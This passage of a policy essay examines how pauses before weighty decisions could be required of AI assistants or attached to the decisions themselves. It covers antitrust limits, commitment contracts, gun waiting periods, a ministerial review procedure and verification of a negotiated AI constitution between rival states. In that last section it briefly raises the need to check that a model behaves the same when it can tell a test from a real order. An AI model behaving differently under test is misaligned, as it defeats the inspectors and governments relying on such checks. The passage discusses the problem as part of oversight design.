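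This greatly affects stake-weighted coverage. In the earlier example, 990 ordinary users each have a weight of 1 and ten leaders each have a weight of 500. A law that kept prompts in place for every ordinary user but none of the leaders would protect 99 per cent of principals but only 17 per cent of the stakes. If it also covered five leaders of large companies, the share of stakes protected would rise to 58 per cent. So a rule for companies could be worth having even if governments ignored it, but it wouldn't answer the objection about heads of government.

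A legislature can sometimes bind the executive, for example by funding an AI system only if the executive logs the pauses the system recommends. Legislators must want this check and be able to find out whether ministers comply. Secrecy makes compliance hardest to verify in military work, where the decisions may matter most.

### Agreements among developers

Developers could also agree to adopt the same pause prompts without waiting for a law. But competitors who agree to add a feature that many customers dislike may be breaking competition law.

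In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive isn't enough to make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed on pause prompts because users would otherwise choose worse assistants would be making a similar argument.

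They would have a better one if the agreement gave customers something they couldn't easily get otherwise, such as a common way to set a pause across assistants. A technical standard that developers were free to ignore would be safer than a promise by each developer to make the prompts compulsory.

European law leaves more room for benefits to society. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of most of the washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement reduced choice and could raise prices, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and pollution would fall. The benefit of a pause prompt is much harder to measure than electricity use, so developers couldn't count on the same approval.

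Even a lawful agreement could fail. Each member could gain customers by making its prompts milder or by selling governments a version without them, and the others might not notice. Developers of open-weight models could stay out of the agreement.

Asking for a law avoids some of these problems. US law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even when they would profit from the result. In 2026, for example, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure to regulate chatbots. They dropped it after other child-safety groups criticised both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Adam's Law as an attempt to build on the measure's framework. A developer can therefore help create rules that also bind its rivals, though it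 may try to write rules that suit its own products.

### The case against uniform pauses

A required pause overrides people who have good reason not to want one. Someone who has spent months deciding to leave a job gains nothing from an assistant's suggestion to sleep on it, and under a uniform rule they couldn't turn the suggestion off or switch to an assistant that doesn't make it. This objection is weak if the rule requires only a short prompt that users can dismiss, but much stronger if it imposes a wait. GAMSTOP largely avoids the objection because people choose the restriction themselves. The case for California's time limits is that children need more protection than adults, but adults may still have to prove their age to avoid the limits.

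Uniform rules can also lead every assistant to make the same mistakes. Suppose a user consults two assistants, each of which overlooks one in five decisions that deserve a pause. If their errors are independent, both will overlook only one decision in 25. If the law makes them use the same test, they overlook the same decisions, and the user is no better protected than with one assistant. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about hiring. When firms all use one algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is the most accurate available to each firm.

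A mistake in a rule that binds every provider would also be harder to discover. While assistants differ, researchers can compare their users' decisions, and people leaving an assistant is a sign that something is wrong. Legislators could preserve some of these differences by requiring assistants to respond to weighty decisions in some documented way, while letting developers choose the wording and timing. But a developer could then comply with a prompt so weak that nobody would notice it.

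A rule triggered by high stakes alone would impose a wait in emergencies, when delay is most dangerous. The near hard stop that delayed patients' treatment is a small example. If such a rule had covered the open-weight model that Hugging Face turned to during its cyberattack, the staff might have had to wait for help. An emergency exception would solve this for honest users, but the person who claims the emergency is usually the person the pause is meant to slow down. Requiring them to justify the claim afterwards would deter some abuse without delaying anyone.

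Finally, whoever writes the rule gains influence over what every assistant urges people to reconsider. China's measures include break reminders and protections for children, but they also prohibit content that incites "subversion of state power" or violates "socialist core values". A government could also use a duty to urge caution for political ends, by requiring assistants to ask protesters to think again while exempting the one its own officials use. The risk is smaller if the rule covers only how a person decides, such as whether they have consulted anyone, and if courts can strike down political uses of it. Where courts can't, the ability to switch to an assistant outside the government's control makes the pause easier to avoid but also protects people from political misuse of the rule.

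## Attaching the pause to the decision instead of the assistant

Rules for AI assistants are hard to apply to governments and people who run their own models. A legislature or company board can avoid this problem by delaying the act itself. If a bank may not release a payment until the next day, it makes no difference which assistant drafted the instruction or whether it urged anyone to wait. A principal who wants to act sooner has to evade, break or change the procedure, which is usually harder than opening an account with another assistant.

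Attaching the pause to the decision works only when someone else has to process it or carry it out. This is usually true of payments, property sales, troop movements and legal orders, but a threat on social media takes effect as soon as the other side reads it. The best evidence on compulsory delays comes from smoking and gun purchases, and nobody seems to have tested them on decisions made with AI advice.

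### Commitments made in advance

Suppose a chief executive knows that she tends to rush acquisitions. In January, with no deal in sight, she asks her board to require a seven-day wait after she approves any purchase above $500 million. The company tells its bank not to release the money until the board chair confirms that the week has passed. In October a seller gives her until midnight to buy. She can easily find an assistant that will draft the contract without questioning her, but the bank still won't pay for a week. She may lose some good deals to faster bidders, but sellers who know about the rule have less reason to set such short deadlines.

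How well the delay works depends on who can lift it. If the chief executive can do it herself, the rule is only a reminder. Her finance director could refuse her request, but may fear for his job if he does. The chair is harder to pressure, but may be unreachable in a real emergency and might use the power to bargain over the deal. The board could let either of two directors shorten the wait, but give neither a vote on the purchase.

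Cancelling the rule must also take time:

effective delay = min{required wait, time needed to cancel the rule}

If she can cancel a seven-day wait by email, the effective delay is the minute it takes to write the email, so cancelling has to take at least seven days too. GAMSTOP works on the same principle.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a commitment people couldn't cancel. A bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered randomly chosen smokers an account that took deposits but allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's savings to charity. The average customer deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

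Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the contract signed it (83 of 781). The researchers gave a surprise test a year after the offer, when no money was at stake. Smokers offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which about 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test, almost two-fifths of those in the largest round of the experiment.

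The contracts may not explain the whole effect. In that largest round, the published rates imply that about 59 of the 515 smokers offered a contract passed the later test, about 15 more than if they had passed at the control group's rate. Only about nine of the 59 had signed. Even if none of those nine would have quit without a contract, about six of the extra successes came from people who hadn't signed. That could be chance, but Giné and colleagues also suggest that hearing about the contract might have encouraged some people to quit.

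Sixty-six per cent of those who signed failed to quit. Most had begun with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, and those who failed added little to it. Many people choose a weak commitment when they can set its terms, and a chief executive might likewise pick a one-hour wait and feel that she had dealt with the problem.

The low take-up is a more serious limit. Almost three-quarters of the smokers offered the contract said they wanted to stop at some point, but only about one in nine signed. Of those who signed, 74 per cent already expected to quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined. If leaders signed up at the same rate, about one in nine would have a binding delay. Take-up among leaders could be even lower, because smokers generally know that smoking harms them, while an overconfident leader doesn't see quick decisions as a bad habit.

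Convenience may raise take-up. About 12 per cent signed when the bank offered to collect deposits every week, compared with 4 per cent when customers had to visit a branch, although the bank offered the branch version only in the early rounds. It might also help if a board asked for the commitment when it appoints a chief executive, who will probably never be more willing to agree. The delay would then not be entirely voluntary, and would begin to resemble a rule that the organisation sets for whoever holds the job.

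### Waiting periods for handguns

Organisations already use many such rules, including second signatures on large payments, board approval for mergers and legislative votes on treaties. Their effect on decision quality is hard to measure because each decision is different. Handgun waiting periods are easier to study because American states have introduced and repealed them at different times and officials record deaths.

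*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined every change in handgun waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. These laws typically make a buyer wait two to seven days for a weapon. The researchers compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with those in other states over the same years, allowing for differences such as income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent.

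States that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ from those that don't, so the researchers also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. Gun homicides again fell by an estimated 17 per cent, and gun suicides by 6 per cent. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so would-be killers apparently didn't just switch weapons. For suicide, some estimates suggested a partial shift to other methods.

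Luca and colleagues acknowledge that policing, drug use and exposure to lead may have changed differently from state to state. The result for suicide also disappeared when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. The Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait, so their effects are hard to separate even with a statistical adjustment.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller effect. The researchers tracked year-to-year changes over the first five years after a law took effect, and estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 1 per cent. Their 95 per cent range runs from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise, which excludes the 17 per cent fall in the earlier study. However, their method assumed that no single gun law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20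 per cent, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. For all gun deaths, they estimated a 5 per cent reduction, with an 86 per cent probability that waiting periods reduce deaths.

The research organisation RAND (2026), where Schell and colleagues work, drew on 207 studies for the last planned edition of its review of gun laws. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides. Some benefit is therefore likely, but 17 per cent is too optimistic to rely on.

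People can also cross a border to avoid the wait. Arnold and Priestley (2025) found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent, as reported in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A company might avoid a delay on acquisitions by buying through a subsidiary in another country. A national government has fewer options, because its own law usually determines whether its orders are valid.

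Waiting periods probably work mainly because anger and despair often pass within days. A leader who has been planning something for a year won't give it up over a weekend. In government, a delay has to help mostly by giving other people time to find a mistake, which they can do only if they know about the decision.

### A minister's order and a second official

Suppose that, by law, an order to close an international gas pipeline takes effect only after 48 hours and a review by a second official, whom the energy minister can't dismiss. The pipeline company may not act on an order until a public registrar has confirmed both the wait and the review.

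1. At 9 am on Monday, the minister decides to cut off a neighbouring country that she believes is about to seize the pipeline. Her usual assistant suggests calling the neighbour's government first. She opens a more compliant assistant, which drafts the order in two minutes.
2. At 9.30 the registrar records the order and the 48 hours begin. The registrar doesn't ask which assistant wrote it.
3. The reviewer receives the order with the evidence behind it. He has to answer in writing whether the intelligence has a second source, which hospitals depend on the gas and how quickly the company could reopen the pipeline. He can't veto the order, and if he hasn't finished by Thursday morning, the cabinet decides whether to go ahead.
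4. On Tuesday he learns that the report of a planned seizure came from a single informant, whom another agency considers unreliable. The minister can withdraw the order or let it take effect at 9.30 on Wednesday.

The minister avoided one suggestion to pause by switching assistants, but the switch didn't save her any time. The procedure also slows a leader who has made up her mind and would have dismissed any suggestion to pause. She still makes the final decision, so the review helps only if new information can change her mind or if others in the government can stop her once they hear what she plans to do.

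If she announces the closure on television on Monday morning, withdrawing it on Wednesday will be humiliating, and the neighbour may already have retaliated. So the law would have to forbid an early announcement, or at least let the review begin in secret.

The minister could try to avoid the delay by claiming an emergency, and emergencies can be difficult to end. In the United States, Congress can vote to end a president's national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019. It would be safer for an emergency order to expire after three days unless the reviewer confirms it, although some acts do lasting damage within that time.

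A government could also replace the reviewer. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox the same evening. The refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours, but they caused a public outcry, and he had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks. To prevent a similar move, the law could keep each order with the reviewer who first received it, even if the government later appointed someone else.

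The government could also change the rule. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour waiting period for handguns in June 2015, as *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* notes in a study of suicide rates. Courts can remove a delay too. New Mexico introduced a seven-day wait for most gun purchases in 2024, and a panel of federal appeals judges held the following year that it violated the constitutional right to bear arms. That December, the full Tenth Circuit declined to reconsider the case, with two judges dissenting (*Ortega v. Grisham*, 2025). A lower court entered final judgment against the law in August 2026, according to AccurateShooter (2026), a website for gun enthusiasts. A minister has no constitutional right to act quickly, but a president might argue that a compulsory delay intrudes on executive powers.

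As with the chief executive's commitment, changing the rule should take longer than obeying it. If an amendment needs 30 days to take effect, the minister gains nothing by proposing one on Monday. A government with a majority can still repeal the procedure in advance, and a government willing to break the law can ignore it, but either course requires far more people than a minister opening another assistant on her phone.

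### Pausing together with a rival

A government may refuse to wait if it expects a rival to use the time. Suppose a two-day pause would improve a country's decision by an amount worth 10, but the country would lose 40 if its rival struck first. If *p* is the probability that the pause leads the rival to strike first, the expected value of pausing is 10 − 40*p*. Pausing unilaterally makes sense only if *p* is below 25 per cent. A leader who thinks the risk is 50 per cent will resent an assistant that urges her to wait, and she may be right to reject its advice.

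A pause that binds both sides can reduce *p*. When the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, American stock exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes. A trader who stopped alone could lose money to others who kept selling, but during the halt nobody can trade. The exchanges can impose the halt because every trade passes through them. Two hostile governments have no such intermediary, so each needs another reason to believe that the other will wait.

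MacAskill and Davidson imagine how AI systems might provide one. In their scenario, country A is six months ahead of country B in AI. Without an agreement on how A's systems would respond to an order to depose B's leaders, B assumes they would obey and threatens to attack A's data centres. In the better version, both countries' systems follow a constitution that the two governments have negotiated and verified. It limits the use of AI for foreign interference, so B's leaders no longer fear that A will overthrow them.

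That constitution works by having the AI systems refuse certain requests. The same arrangement could also include a pause. For example, both countries' systems could wait 48 hours before helping with any attack on the other country's infrastructure. Switching assistants would then break an agreement with a foreign power, as long as the agreement covered every system the government could use and the other side could detect the switch.

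MacAskill and Davidson call the general approach "compromise alignment". Developers would work out what AI behaviour a broad coalition of those with hard power could accept, and get their agreement before AI becomes capable enough to threaten them. This differs from building an AI to follow the intentions of one person or group, or a single moral theory. Rival governments share some interests here. The US government would not want any AI to try to overthrow it, and the Chinese government would not want foreign militaries to use AI to help overthrow the Communist Party.

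Such a compromise depends on who takes part. Governments have good reason to agree to delay attacks on each other, but much less reason to delay arresting their own critics. One side may also distrust the wording. In another of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a company in country A writes principles about "resisting authoritarianism" into its AI's constitution, and country B concludes the AI is a tool for spreading A's ideology. A clause that only requires a two-day wait might be easier to negotiate, because neither side would have to endorse the other's values.

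Verification is harder. MacAskill and Davidson would ideally like outsiders to be able to check that a company's AI really follows its published rules, but they don't explain how. For a pause between rival countries, inspectors would need to establish at least four things:

- which AI systems each government could use for the acts in question, including secret ones
- that the model they examined is the one in operation, with the same instructions and surrounding software
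- that the model actually waits when it should, even if it can tell a test from a real order
- that nobody fine-tunes or replaces it after the inspection

Some of the tools exist. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a model's file hasn't changed, and government institutes already test models' abilities. But a fingerprint doesn't reveal how the model will behave, and tests can't cover everything. Each side would also have to let its rival examine some of its most secret software. No two rival governments are publicly known to have such a system, so the verified constitution remains a proposal.

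Inspectors also offer little protection during a 48-hour pause if they need a week to discover that one side has switched to another model. This delay is especially serious if a country would gain more by striking during its rival's pause than by observing its own, because it would have a reason to cheat even if it trusted the other side.

For some decisions, inspectors can check the action more easily than the AI that advised on it. If both countries store their nuclear warheads away from their missiles, a launch takes hours whatever an assistant advises, and inspectors can look at the warheads without examining any software. Cyberattacks and decisions about AI research give inspectors much less to see, so a reciprocal pause would be hardest to verify for some of the decisions that worry Forethought most.

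### What the assistant can still do

The assistant's advice is still useful when a delay is compulsory. When the energy minister asks for a draft, the assistant can tell her that the order needs a review and can't take effect before Wednesday. A compliant assistant has the same reason to mention this, since an order that skips the procedure has no legal force. Unlike advice to sleep on it, this warning helps even an impatient minister get what she wants, so she would have no reason to switch assistants to avoid it.

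The assistant can also prepare the review. It might find that the intelligence has only one source, list the hospitals that need gas and draft questions for the neighbour's ambassador. The reviewer should use a different assistant, or at least start from the original documents. If he reads only a summary by the assistant that drafted the order, he may repeat its mistakes.

The delay makes such suggestions easier to accept. Without the law, calling the neighbour's government might postpone the order by several hours, which could be enough to make the minister look for another assistant. With the law, she has to wait until Wednesday anyway, so the call takes only 20 minutes of her time. In the cost model, *f* falls from hours to minutes while *b* stays the same. More of the assistant's suggestions would then pass Forethought's test of whether the user would thank it for them.

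If no procedure exists, an assistant could offer to help set one up. The best time is probably a quiet week, perhaps after a rushed decision has gone badly. The chief executive might ask it to draft a seven-day rule for her board, and the delay would then apply whichever assistant she used. The smoking experiment suggests that most people would decline the offer. But declining takes a few seconds, so an assistant that asks once a year gives them little reason to switch.
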